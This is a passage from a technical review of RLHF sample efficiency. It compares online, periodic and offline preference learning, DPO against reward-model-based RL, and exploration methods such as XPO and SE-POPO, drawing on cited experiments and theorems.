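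The tenfold saving can't be credited to fresh labels alone, because online and offline RLHF differ in much more than the freshness of their labels. For example, online RLHF samples 16 responses per prompt and trains the policy on the ones with the highest and lowest estimated rewards, while offline RLHF uses random pairs. Comparing offline with periodic RLHF isolates the effect of fresh labels much better, because both use the same kind of reward model and the same training procedure. Periodic RLHF did better than offline RLHF, which is good evidence that fresh feedback helps, though by less than tenfold.

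The setup also favoured offline RLHF in one way. Asghari and colleagues saved the policy at regular intervals and kept the version that the simulator scored highest on a set of test prompts, which protected offline RLHF from the worst overoptimisation. A developer without a reliable measure of true reward might easily have stopped training too late.

#### The collapse that fresh labels did not prevent

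Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed, even though the reward model kept receiving new labels. Developers could go back to a policy saved before the collapse or use a lower learning rate to delay the collapse, but Asghari and colleagues found that both remedies worked less well than their own fix.

The fix is a small change to the policy update. Let p be the reward model's probability that response A beats response B. Without the fix, the signal for A is p − 1/2 and the signal for B is the same number with the opposite sign. A positive signal makes a response more probable and a negative one makes it less probable. Asghari and colleagues add a small positive constant ε, which they call an "affirmative nudge", to every signal:

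signal for A = p − 1/2 + ε

If p is 0.8, the signals are +0.3 for A and −0.3 for B. Adding an illustrative ε of 0.05 changes them to +0.35 and −0.25, so training reinforces the better response slightly more than it suppresses the worse one.

This probably helps partly because making a response less probable makes other text more probable, which can include text that the policy would hardly ever have written. Adding a constant to every signal would make no difference on average if responses came from exactly the policy's own distribution. But here each token came from the policy's five most probable choices, so adding the constant shifts probability towards those five and away from the thousands of unlikely tokens that could turn a response into nonsense.

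The collapse matters for premise 5 because it shows that the result depends on the training algorithm as well as the labels. Someone who compared offline RLHF with an older online algorithm, and ran both long enough, might have concluded that fresh feedback was harmful. Asghari and colleagues developed all four methods by trial and error, so more work on the offline method might have narrowed the gap.

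The reward model also mattered. Updating the policy directly from the simulator's choices, as Guo and colleagues do, improved somewhat on offline RLHF but fell well short of online RLHF. The reward model probably helps because it can score many responses that nobody has labelled. Online RLHF samples 2,048 responses for every 64 labels, and the reward model's scores determine which of them the policy learns from.

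#### The 1,000-fold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that their algorithm would need only 1 million labels to match offline RLHF with 1 billion. They had 200,000 training prompts and labelled one pair for each, so this projection requires extrapolating the offline curve to about 5,000 times as many labels as they had.

They fitted each method's win rate after n labels with the formula

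win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

where a and b are constants for that method. A larger b means that the remaining losses shrink faster as labels accumulate. To go from a tenfold gain at 20,000 labels to a 1,000-fold gain at 1 million, b has to be about 2.2 times as large for their algorithm as for offline RLHF. If the true ratio were 1.8, the gain at 1 million labels would be only about 230-fold. The projection is therefore very sensitive to the slopes of the two curves, which the researchers had to estimate from a much narrower range of data.

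The formula also assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison if they had enough labels. Offline RLHF may well level off sooner, because labels on the initial model's outputs might never correct some errors. In that case, no number of offline labels would be enough, and the gain would be larger than projected. But the online method may level off too, since a 9-billion-parameter model has limited writing ability. I would treat the tenfold gain as a measurement and the 1,000-fold gain as a guess about the direction of the trend.

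#### One simulator for labelling and grading

The same simulator supplied the training labels and graded the final policies, so the results don't show faults that affect both. If the simulator overrates confident answers, for example, the policy will learn to write them and the evaluation will count them as wins. A more efficient algorithm would learn to do this faster and get a higher score for it.

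The experiment is therefore good evidence about how quickly each method learns the simulator's preferences, but weaker evidence about how much people would like the results. Asghari and colleagues used a simulator much larger than the policy to better imitate the complexity of human choices. The simulator's choices are still more consistent than a crowd's, because they all come from one reward function with random noise added. Real labellers disagree about what makes a good answer, and they may tire or change their standards.

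Simulations also leave out some of the difficulty of collecting fresh feedback from people. Computation may not be a major obstacle. Online RLHF generates about 32 responses per label and offline RLHF about 4, so the totals are similar when online RLHF uses a tenth as many labels. Waiting is a bigger problem. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes more than 300 updates, and each update has to wait for people to finish the previous batch. A simulator returns labels immediately and needs no quality control, which was the part of the online loop that gave Ziegler and colleagues the most trouble.

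### The experiments side by side

Ziegler and colleagues' summarization experiment and Bai and colleagues' controlled test are the only two of these experiments that used people for all the labels, gave both sides the same number of labels and had a clear winner. Both favoured fresh feedback, as did the simulated comparison between periodic and offline RLHF. These results make premise 5 likely for difficult tasks if we measure effort in labels, but the evidence is much weaker if we measure it in money and time.

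None of the three studies tracked the reward model's errors from round to round, so none showed that correcting those errors caused the improvement. Wolf and colleagues did track the errors, but they didn't compare their results with those from a fixed dataset of the same size.

| Setting | Source of labels | Equal label count? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues: Atari and simulated robots | Program that knows the true reward | Yes, or nearly | Early labels alone did poorly |
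| Ziegler and colleagues: summaries | People | Yes, 60,000 | Fresh labels won 64% and 65% |
| Ziegler and colleagues: story style | People | Yes, 5,000 | Tie |
| Bai and colleagues: helpful chatbot | People | Yes, about 44,000 | Crowdworkers clearly preferred the mixture with fresh labels |
| Guo and colleagues: large AI judge | AI for fresh labels, people for fixed ones | No, far more fresh labels | Fresh labels won 59–64% and lost 4–20% |
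| Guo and colleagues: judge the same size as the policy, summaries | AI for fresh labels, people for fixed ones | No, far more fresh labels | Near tie for human raters; fixed labels ahead for an AI evaluator |
| Ye and Benton: stories and research plans | Stronger AI model | No fixed dataset to compare | Full gain with 3 to 10 times fewer gradings than grading every output |
| Asghari and colleagues: periodic against offline | Simulator | Yes | Periodic did better |
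| Asghari and colleagues: information-directed against offline | Simulator | No, under 20,000 against 200,000 | Equal performance |

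## How much comes from sampling alone, without new labels

Many results that people cite in favour of online training come from sampling alone, with a scorer trained on existing data and no new human feedback. Policies trained this way usually beat policies trained by DPO on a fixed dataset.

It is odd that this works, because DPO can learn directly from the same preference dataset that trained the scorer. By the data processing inequality, a result in information theory, processing data can lose information about its source but can't add any. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, point out that training a reward model can therefore only lose information about preferences, and that sampling from the policy can't bring it back. In principle, the reward model and the reference policy together determine the optimal policy without any samples.

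They also proved that RL against the reward model and DPO on the original pairs give the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same reward functions and training finds the exact optimum. This holds no matter how many pairs there are or which outputs they contain.

In their experiments, online DPO did better than offline DPO, although both relied on the same human comparisons of Reddit summaries. They trained a reward model and an offline DPO policy on those comparisons, starting from the same supervised model. For the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries per prompt, the reward model ranked them, and DPO learned from the top and bottom ones. The optimiser, settings and number of updates were the same for both versions. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, whether training used the full preference dataset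 or a small fraction of it. A round of online DPO even improved a policy that had already been through offline DPO on the same pairs, and improved it more than a second offline pass over those pairs did.

The inequality limits how much information there is, but not how well an algorithm uses it. The rules of chess already determine the best move in every position, yet people get better by playing practice games against themselves. So the question is what information offline training fails to use.

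### What Tang and colleagues ruled out

Tang and colleagues tested five possible answers. In their main comparison, an 11-billion-parameter gold model relabelled public datasets of summaries and chatbot conversations. A proxy preference model trained on those labels then ranked the online policies' samples, so the samples needed no fresh labels. The online and offline policies both used the IPO loss and differed only in where their outputs came from.

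The advantage may come from coverage, since an online policy learns from a far wider range of outputs. To test this, the researchers saved every pair that an online run had generated, shuffled the pairs, and trained a new policy on them offline, so that only the order of the outputs and labels changed. The new policy did little better than the ordinary offline policies, except on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. So with this loss, having the right outputs isn't enough, because a policy also has to learn from them at about the time it is likely to produce them.

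Tang and colleagues tested whether better outputs would make the fixed dataset more useful. They had fully trained online policies write both outputs in each pair, and the gold model, which simulates the human labeller, gave them new labels. A policy trained offline on these much better outputs improved only slightly on the supervised model. Pairs with at least one output from the supervised model worked better.

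This matters for premise 5 because it means that labels on a good policy's outputs may be nearly useless to a policy that is very unlikely to produce them. It fits Meta's decision to use only the latest batches of preference data for Llama 3's DPO stage. It isn't evidence against iterated RLHF, because there the policy being trained produces the outputs, and a reward model can apply what it learns to other outputs.

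The loss function mattered more than the size of the policy. IPO and DPO are contrastive losses, which raise the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one. When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with plain imitation of the better output in each pair, online training still beat offline training on most tasks, but training on the shuffled data now did about as well as the online run, so coverage explains most of the gap for imitation. On Chatbot Arena, offline imitation matched online imitation and did slightly better at high KL divergences. Increasing the policy size to as much as 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap between ordinary offline and online training only slowly.

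A policy trained with a contrastive loss can also serve as a classifier, because the change in its probabilities implies which of two outputs it rates higher. The offline policies classified 60–70% of the pairs in the fixed dataset correctly. The online policies scored slightly below 50%, no better than guessing, yet they wrote better outputs. Among the offline policies, accuracy was almost unrelated to output quality.

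This is possible because a policy can classify a pair correctly while becoming less likely to write either output, as long as the probability of the rejected output falls by more. The probability of the preferred outputs did fall during offline training, and by more than in the online runs. The lost probability must go to other outputs, which are not in the offline training data.

### Keeping the policy near the reference

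Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) formalized this weakness as a theorem in *The Importance of Online Data*. Their analysis assumes that neither method receives new labels.

Suppose the reference policy outputs A and B about half the time each, and gibberish once in a million samples. People compare A with B, and their labels imply that A should be twice as probable as B. A policy that outputs A two thirds of the time and B one third fits these labels perfectly. So does a policy that outputs A a third of the time, B a sixth of the time, and gibberish the other half. Both fit because the DPO loss depends only on how the odds between A and B have changed from the reference policy, and none of the comparisons include gibberish.

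RL distinguishes these policies because it computes the KL penalty on the policy's own samples. The sensible policy is 0.06 nats from the reference, and the one that writes gibberish is 6.2 nats away. At β = 0.5, the penalty lowers the gibberish policy's reward by about 3.1 points. DPO is derived from the same objective, but it applies the penalty only through the outputs in its dataset.

Song and colleagues measure coverage by the largest ratio between the probability a policy gives an output and the probability the reference policy gives it. Call this ratio C. For both methods, the shortfall from the best possible policy is at most proportional to

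C × √(average squared error of the learned reward on the reference policy's outputs)

For DPO, C has to cover every policy that training might return, but for RL it only has to cover policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. For example, if the reward model's scores stay between −3 and 3 and β is 0.5, RL can't move the policy more than 12 nats from the reference. C can still be very large within that distance, so the theorem's guarantee is better for RL than for DPO but doesn't ensure a good result.

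This explanation is easy to test because the penalty needs samples but no labels or scores. Song and colleagues' method, HyPO, runs DPO on the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on the policy's own samples. On Reddit summaries, it raised the win rate by four to six points, from 42.2% to 46.4% for a 1.4-billion-parameter model and from 44.4% to 50.5% for a 2.8-billion-parameter one. It also cut the KL divergence by 40% and 29%, respectively.

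HyPO still did worse than PPO on the same task, so the penalty isn't the whole explanation. Swamy and colleagues also report that their online and offline runs had very different results even though both used the same DPO regulariser.

### Judging may be simpler than writing

Swamy and colleagues favour a different explanation, that a good output can be easier to recognise than to produce. To check a route through a maze, you only need to see that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to walk the maze you need to know the right turn at every junction. If summarisation is similar, a few thousand comparisons might be enough to learn what a good summary looks like but not how to write one. The reward model learns the simpler task of recognising a good summary. RL then searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas offline DPO has to search all policies.

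The additional help comes from an assumption, built into how neural networks learn, that simple reward functions are more likely to be right, so this doesn't contradict the data processing inequality.

Several of their experiments count against other explanations. Having the policy sample on nearly three times as many prompts barely helped, so the gain doesn't come from the number of samples. The online round also kept its advantage when all the labelled outputs came from the supervised model, so the reward model doesn't need unusually varied data. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as reward models of the policy's size, which suggests that judging summaries is simpler than writing them.

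If the hypothesis is right, the advantage should also disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tried two such tasks. In the first, summaries were only two words long, so there was little writing to learn, and online DPO gained about one point at most. In the second, the true reward was a version of ROUGE that measures overlap with a summary written by a person. A perfect judge would have to know that summary for every post, and anyone who knew it could copy it. Online DPO gained nothing on this task, although another pass of offline DPO still helped slightly, so the policy had not reached its limit.

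These are good tests, but both use the same Reddit posts, and a two-word summary also leaves less room for improvement of any kind. The hypothesis further predicts that offline training will catch up once there are enough labels. The gap stayed roughly constant across the dataset sizes they tried, so this prediction is still untested.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) explains more exactly why DPO's task is harder. A reward model scores a finished output, but a policy can only choose the first token well if it accounts for the value of everything that might follow. That value depends on both the reward and how likely the reference policy is to produce each continuation, so even a simple reward can become complicated when a policy has to represent it token by token.

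One theoretical comparison of reward models and DPO uses a two-token task with d features, of which only k affect part of the reward. With n comparisons and no fresh labels, the error of a suitably trained reward model is at most about √(k log d / n), while DPO's is at least about d/n. Ignoring constants, if 10 features out of 10,000 matter and there are 10,000 comparisons, these bounds are about 0.1 and 1. But d/n shrinks faster as n grows, and the bounds cross at about 1.1 million comparisons, so the result shows an advantage for reward models only when labels are scarce. In an experiment with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 and between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, separate reward models also predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit ones when data was scarce.

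### When the scorer is the weak link

All this assumes that the reward model can represent what people want. Shi and colleagues also worked out what happens if it can't, or if the policy can't represent the best behaviour. To isolate these limits, they gave every method unlimited labels:

| What the models can represent | Which method does better |
|---|---|
| Reward model and policy both adequate | RLHF and DPO tie |
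| Adequate reward model, limited policy | RLHF, or a tie |
| Limited reward model, adequate policy | DPO, or a tie |
| Both limited in the same way | RLHF and offline DPO tie, but online DPO can beat both |
| Both limited, one more than the other | Either can win |

In this comparison, RLHF and offline DPO use only labels on the reference policy's outputs. Online DPO also gets true preference labels on its new samples, so its win in the fourth row shows the benefit of new labels. Like the straight line fitted to summary length, a limited model can't be accurate everywhere, but new labels make it accurate on the outputs the current policy produces. When the reward model is adequate and the policy is limited, however, online DPO sometimes does no better than offline DPO and worse than RLHF.

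The third row is the clearest case for skipping the reward model. Shi and colleagues suggest that this case may explain why DPO beat PPO in the original DPO paper. The reward model in that experiment started from GPT-2 Large and was probably weak.

*RLHF Workflow* trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in three rounds. In each round, the latest policy generated eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts, a fixed reward model picked the best and the worst, and DPO trained on all the pairs collected so far. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers with its own, the iterated policy had a length-corrected win rate of 37.2%. The same starting model scored 22.5% after one pass of ordinary DPO and 10.2% before any preference training.

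Sampling may not account for all of those 15 points. The reward model was trained on a mixture of about 850,000 public comparisons, roughly two thirds of them labeled by GPT models. If the ordinary DPO run used fewer comparisons, the reward model gave the iterated policy extra information about preferences as well as ranking its samples.

With a different public reward model, UltraRM-13B, the same procedure scored 20.7%, slightly below ordinary DPO. UltraRM-13B rewarded length more strongly, and the policy's answers grew longer. When the researchers used their own reward model and subtracted a small length penalty from its scores, the policy wrote answers about 40% shorter and scored 41.9%. However, its score on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, fell from 29.1 to 22.1, no better than ordinary DPO. The choice of scorer and benchmark can therefore change the result by as many points as three rounds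 of sampling.

### What true labels add in theory

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct theoretical argument for collecting data in rounds. If the first batch of labels is large enough, training on it moves the policy closer to the optimal one. The new policy's outputs then cover the optimal policy's outputs better, so the next batch of the same size is more informative, and the error shrinks by a constant factor each round.

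Here C measures how poorly the starting policy covers the optimal one, R limits how far apart they can be, and ε is the error that the developer will accept. Up to constants and some logarithms, the numbers of labels needed are

starting policy's outputs only: C / ε²

DPO on the latest policy's outputs: the larger of C × log(R/ε) and R² / ε²

If every label comes from the starting policy, greater precision takes many more labels, because poor coverage multiplies the number needed at every level of precision. With rounds, the developer still needs extra labels to make up for poor coverage, but only a modest number of times. If C is a million, R is 14 and ε is 0.1, the formulas give about 100 million labels from the starting policy alone and about 5 million with rounds.

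Kim and colleagues present this as a comparison of on-policy and offline learning, but their proof assumes that every new pair gets a fresh label drawn from people's true preferences. The lower bound of C/ε² applies to any method whose labelled pairs all come from the starting policy, whatever the method does with them afterwards. That includes RL with a frozen reward model, since its samples and scores all derive from the original labels. So in the worst case, sampling alone can't improve on this slow rate. The bound depends on a deliberately difficult starting policy and a simplified class of models, so ordinary training may do better.

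Under a slightly stronger assumption, the theory also implies that the best schedule for collecting labels uses large batches at the start, when coverage is poor, and another large batch at the end, for precision. Ziegler and colleagues collected many labels early but very few late.

The experiments in the same paper don't test the theorem's assumption about true preferences, because a fixed reward model supplied all the labels. On general chat, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model began with a length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate of 32.0%. Three passes of off-policy DPO raised this to 41.3%, and three rounds of on-policy DPO raised it to 45.4%. Offline training achieved about 69% of the on-policy improvement. The remaining 31% comes from fresh labels if the reward model represents human labelers, or from sampling if it is just a scorer. GPT-4 judged the results, so the experiment can't show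 which interpretation is better.

### How often the policy needs to sample

Sampling after every update takes a lot of compute. Semi-online training takes less, because the policy samples a large batch, trains on it for a while, and then samples again. Several of these results come from such schedules. *RLHF Workflow* used three batches, and Swamy and colleagues got their 10 to 12 points from a single batch.

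Tang and colleagues tested how much delay a policy can tolerate by shuffling the saved online data to different degrees. With light shuffling, the policy learned from outputs slightly older or newer than its own and performed just as well. Performance dropped sharply only with heavier shuffling. This is encouraging because human feedback is bound to arrive late. But the labels came from a frozen proxy, so the test doesn't show whether a reward model trained on stale outputs stays accurate.

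A policy may not need new samples if the outputs the reward model rates highest are already well represented in the offline data. Tang and colleagues cite work by Tajwar and colleagues, who found no clear gain from online training in that case. This may be why offline methods did so well on Chatbot Arena.

### How much is left for new labels

The main comparisons of Tang and colleagues and Swamy and colleagues used no new feedback, so new feedback can't explain their results. *RLHF Workflow* used no new human feedback, so that can't explain its results either. Results like these support sampling and using a good scorer. People often cite them as evidence that RLHF should be iterative, but they would look the same if premises 3 and 4 were false.

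In the experiments of Ziegler et al., Bai et al., and Asghari et al., even the policies trained without fresh labels learned from their own samples. Any improvement from fresh labels in those experiments was in addition to the improvement from sampling.

Researchers have measured both gains on Reddit summaries, which allows a rough estimate of how much comes from sampling and how much from new labels. Swamy and colleagues found that sampling raised the win rate by about 11 points, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.44 under the Bradley-Terry formula if the win rates are near 50%. Ziegler and colleagues found that training with fresh labels beat training with labels on the original model's outputs 64% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of 0.58. If the two gains add, new labels would account for a little over half of the total.

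This share is very uncertain. The two experiments used different models and different judges, and no experiment described so far used human labels to train all three kinds of policy side by side. Ziegler and colleagues' other results suggest that chance can move a win rate by about 10 points, which alone would put the share anywhere between 27% and 70%. On their cheerful stories, where the policies trained on fresh and old labels tied, the share was about zero.

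The share of the gain that comes from new labels probably also rises as training continues. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the proxy preference model ranked the online policy's outputs less and less accurately as the policy moved away from the original data. Early in training, a policy can gain a lot from rankings that are still mostly right. Later, drawing more samples produces more wrong rankings, which only new labels can correct.

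## Choosing outputs the reward model is unsure about

Ordinary RL finds reward-model errors by accident, and mostly finds outputs that the reward model overrates. Labellers rarely see underrated ones, such as the blunt but excellent answer in the earlier example. Iterated RLHF also uses many labels on comparisons whose results the reward model could already predict. A developer who can sample far more outputs than people can label might do better by choosing the comparisons that would improve the reward model most.

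### Asking where an ensemble disagrees

One way to find such comparisons is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and see where their predictions differ. Christiano and colleagues trained each member on a different random sample of the labels, drawn with replacement, so each sample left out about 37% of the labels. The members' predictions can differ a lot when only one or two labels are relevant to a comparison, but they end up similar when hundreds are.

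For each prompt, the developer samples several outputs and forms pairs. Each reward model in an ensemble predicts how likely people are to prefer the first output in each pair. The developer then sends the labeller the pair for which these predictions vary most.

Take the user who asks whether a budget adds up. Three ensemble members put the flattering answer 2 points above the good one, 1 point above it and 2 points below it. They put the good answer above the plain one by 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8 points. The Bradley-Terry formula turns these gaps into predictions:

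| Prediction | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering beats good | 88% | 73% | 12% | 33 points |
| Good beats plain | 77% | 73% | 69% | 3 points |

The variance is about 100 times as large for the first pair, so that pair goes to the labeller. People would choose the good answer about 95% of the time. When they do, member 1 has a loss of 2.1 and member 3 has a loss of 0.1, so retraining changes member 1 far more.

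*Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) uses a cruder measure that counts only votes. If a fraction p of the members prefer the first output, it measures disagreement as p × (1 − p). The disagreement is 0.22 for the first pair here and zero for the second.

Disagreement between the members is different from uncertainty about which output the labeller will prefer. If all three members gave each output in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred, the labeller's choice would be as uncertain as possible, but training on the label would probably improve them little, because people may be split on that pair.

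The rule has had mixed results. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues found that on some tasks it led to worse performance than choosing pairs at random. They called the rule a crude approximation and said that a developer would ideally estimate how valuable the human's answer about each pair would be.

Later tests on simulated robots were somewhat more favourable. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), choosing by disagreement helped in some environments and made no difference in others. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) found that it beat random choice on a running robot when the ensemble started with 25, 50 or 100 labels, most clearly with 50. Probably 25 labels were too few to make the ensemble's disagreements informative, while 100 were enough to train a good reward model even with random choice. In *LEMUR* (2026),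 picking the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger than needed brought a modest gain, and random choice recovered most of the achievable reward. The amount of behaviour each comparison covered mattered more than which comparisons people saw.

### Doubts worth resolving

Choosing pairs by disagreement can waste labels on comparisons that don't matter. Suppose the policy also samples two rude answers. All three members score both far below the good answer but disagree strongly about which is worse. The rule may send that pair to the labeller, although the label would hardly change what the best policy does.

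Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, tested this concern on a language model. For each prompt, Google's small Gemini Nano model wrote 100 candidate responses, and a selection rule picked two for comparison. A simulated rater built on the much larger Gemini Pro chose between them. After every 32 choices, the researchers updated the reward model, which for the uncertainty-based rules was an ensemble of ten small networks. They compared four rules:

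- **Passive exploration** takes two responses at random.
- **Boltzmann exploration** favours responses with high predicted reward and ignores uncertainty.
- **Infomax** takes the pair on which the ensemble's predictions vary most.
- **Double Thompson sampling** draws a random ensemble member and takes its favourite response, then draws members again until one has a different favourite.

In the example above, two members rank the flattering answer highest and one ranks the good answer highest, so double Thompson sampling would always compare those two. It would never pick either of the rude answers, because neither is any member's favourite.

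To measure progress, the researchers had the learned reward model pick the best of 100 new responses, then checked how often the simulator would prefer that pick to an ordinary Gemini Nano response. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling, which did best overall. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many comparisons to match what passive exploration achieved with 30,000. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax kept collecting information whether or not it helped to identify good responses. This may also explain some of the failures in 2017.

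Uncertainty also helped the reward model recover from mistakes. For one prompt, the simulator preferred one response to another 57.5% of the time. The Boltzmann reward model still ranked the two in the wrong order after 40,000 comparisons. The ensemble trained with double Thompson sampling also ranked them incorrectly for a while, but its uncertainty range included the correct order, and it eventually learned that order.

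However, the language model never changed. Picking the best of 100 responses moves only about 3.6 nats from the original distribution, so the reward models never had to score the strange outputs that long RL training produces. The experiment shows that good selection helps a reward model learn faster near that original distribution, but not that it repairs the errors a trained policy exposes. The information-directed method that Asghari and colleagues tested did update the policy, and it also beat random selection.

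### Optimism and exploratory preference optimization

Choosing well among the policy's samples can't help if the policy never samples the best output. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proved that online DPO can fail for this reason even when every round adds a new label drawn from people's true preferences. In the paper's example, there are two possible outputs, and the reference policy almost never produces the better one. With some fixed probability, every policy that online DPO trains in the first ½ × exp(1/(8β)) rounds is at least 1/8 of a point below the best achievable penalised reward. That is about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01 and about 36 billion at β = 0.005.

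Optimism is a standard remedy in RL theory. The learner estimates each option's value as the highest its data still allow, then chooses the option with the highest estimate. If that estimate is right, the learner earns a high reward, and if it is too high, the learner gets the evidence it needs to correct it.

Measuring uncertainty directly is expensive for a large language model, so Xie and colleagues built optimism into the DPO loss. In each round of exploratory preference optimization (XPO), the current policy writes one output, the reference policy writes another, and a labeller compares them. Training then minimises

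α × Σ log π(reference output) − Σ log logistic(β × log(π(A) / ref(A)) − β × log(π(B) / ref(B)))

Here π is the policy being trained, ref is the reference policy, A is the preferred output in each comparison, and B is the rejected one. Both sums run over all rounds so far.

The second sum is the ordinary DPO loss, which fits the policy to the labels. The first sum is the exploration bonus, which lowers the probability of outputs the reference policy has written and leaves more probability for outputs it seldom writes. The constant α sets the strength of the bonus, and with α = 0 the method is almost the same as online DPO.

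Lowering the probabilities of familiar outputs is a form of optimism. For any output, the policy's implied reward minus β × log(π / ref) equals β × log Z, which is also the best penalised reward that any policy could earn on that prompt. If the rewards of familiar outputs stay fixed, lowering their probabilities therefore implies a higher β × log Z. The policy then behaves as if something better than the familiar outputs exists.

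In the previous section's gibberish example, the DPO loss couldn't distinguish a sensible policy from one that gives half its probability to gibberish. Moving that half lowers the log-probability of both ordinary outputs by 0.69, so the bonus favours the move by lowering the XPO loss by 0.69α for every past reference output. In the next round, people will probably see the gibberish and reject it, and the DPO term will then penalise it. If the unfamiliar output had been excellent, the bonus would have led XPO to discover it in the same way. XPO makes use of the freedom to move probability to unfamiliar outputs, which is dangerous in offline DPO, but it relies on new labels to correct the bad guesses.

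After T comparisons, XPO's guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the best policy found falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times

(V + R) × e^(2R) × √(C × log(|Π| × T / δ) × log²T / T)

R is the range of the true rewards, and |Π| is the number of policies that training could return. V limits how far those policies can differ from the reference policy, since every output's log probability ratio is at most V/β in absolute value. C measures how well the best single distribution could cover all of those policies' outputs. It doesn't depend on whether the reference policy covers them, so in the two-output example C is at most 2 no matter how rarely the reference policy produces the better output.

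The proof assumes that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, that the optimal policy is among those training could return, and that training finds the exact minimum of the loss in every round. The last assumption is doubtful for a neural network. Xie and colleagues note that the bonus makes the loss non-convex, so training can get stuck, and they expect this to get worse as β shrinks.

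### How optimistic methods can fail

Some bonuses meant to encourage exploration fail to do so. One design trains the reward model to fit the labels while also raising the highest reward a policy can achieve after a penalty for diverging from the reference policy. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* proves that, with the standard KL penalty, this bonus doesn't change the policy. Training can increase the bonus by adding the same constant to every score, which changes no predicted choice. With some other measures of divergence, the bonus pulls the policy back towards outputs that the reference policy already produces often.

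XPO avoids this problem because its bonus refers specifically to outputs from the reference policy. The paper counts the developers' implementations of XPO and two similar methods as valid special cases of its General Exploratory Bonus (GEB). GEB adds a term that depends on the reference policy's probabilities and offsets the pull towards familiar outputs.

A more serious limitation is the factor e^(2R) in XPO's guarantee. The number of labels needed for a given accuracy grows with its square, e^(4R). If rewards range over 3 points, as in the three-answer example, e^(4R) is about 160,000.

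In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to lopsided comparisons. Suppose two new answers are 5 and 6 points better than an old one. They beat it 99.3% and 99.8% of the time, so comparing each with the old answer gives almost no information about which new answer is better. Each new answer needs about 500 labels before the expected difference in win rates is as large as its standard error. If the leads are 10 and 11 points, each needs about 75,000. Comparing the two new answers directly takes about 4 labels in either case, because they are only one point apart.

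Their method, SE-POPO, therefore keeps replacing the opponent. It runs in stages, and the policy from one stage writes the comparison outputs for the next. It also applies optimism to the chance of beating that opponent instead of to the reward. The number of labels it needs is at most about

d × R⁷ × log(number of reward functions / δ) / ε²

where ε is the acceptable shortfall and d is the number of features that determine preferences. Doubling the reward range from 3 to 6 multiplies this bound by 128, but it multiplies XPO's e^(4R) by more than 160,000. The main proof assumes that the probability of preferring one output to another is a linear function of known features, though Chen and colleagues also give a more general version. Like XPO's guarantee, it needs the true reward function to be among those the method considers.

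Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, found that a method can identify the right uncertainty but collect feedback about something else. VPO, another optimistic method, gives a bonus to outputs whose reward is uncertain relative to a fixed baseline, but then compares two outputs from the current policy. Suppose there are three outputs, the best is the baseline, and the first comparison happens not to include it. The bonus makes the other two look as attractive as possible, so the policy concentrates on them. People then compare those two with each other, which gives no information about how either compares with the best one.

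Li and Yan prove that in such a case VPO has at least a 16% chance of staying half a point or more below the optimum for ½ × exp(R/β) rounds. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, that is about 240 million rounds.

Comparing against the reference policy, as XPO does, can fail too. If the reference policy nearly always writes a bad output, two much better outputs will both beat it almost every time, so the comparisons don't show which of the two is better. The proven harm is much milder in this case, with at least a 1-in-64 chance of a shortfall of 0.01 or more.

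Li and Yan's method compares an output from the latest policy with one from the policy before it. Meta did something similar for Llama 2, partly for practical reasons. Li and Yan bound the method's regret, which is its total shortfall over T rounds. Regret grows no faster than T^((β+1)/(β+2)), apart from logarithmic factors, and only polynomially with the reward range. When β is near zero, this is close to √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks roughly as 1/√T.

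However, the bound also grows at least as fast as the square of the number of possible outputs, and the proof covers only a single prompt with a fixed list of outputs. The result supports a principle for choosing comparisons, but a language model has far too many possible outputs for the bound to give a useful estimate of how many labels a chatbot would need.

### What happens on language models

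The experiments on language models tell us much less than the proofs might suggest. XPO, SE-POPO and GEB each ran for three rounds on models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a reward or preference model supplied all the labels. The table gives win rates or benchmark scores after the third round:

| Test | Iterative DPO | XPO | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues: AlpacaEval 2 | 27.3 | 29.4 | – |
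| Xie and colleagues: Arena-Hard | 24.9 | 27.2 | – |
| Chen and colleagues: AlpacaEval 2 | 36.1 | 38.2 | 40.1 (SE-POPO) |
| GEB paper: new prompts, Llama 3 | 73.1 | 72.4 | 74.3–75.0 (GEB) |
| GEB paper: new prompts, Mistral | 78.4 | 79.7 | 79.7–81.0 (GEB) |

The gains are mostly positive but small. Xie and colleagues warn that repeating a run with a different random seed can change the win rates on their two chat benchmarks by 3 or 4 points, more than XPO gained on either. Chen and colleagues also tested new prompts, with the preference model that had supplied the training labels as the judge. Iterative DPO, XPO and SE-POPO scored 72.4%, 73.0% and 73.3%.

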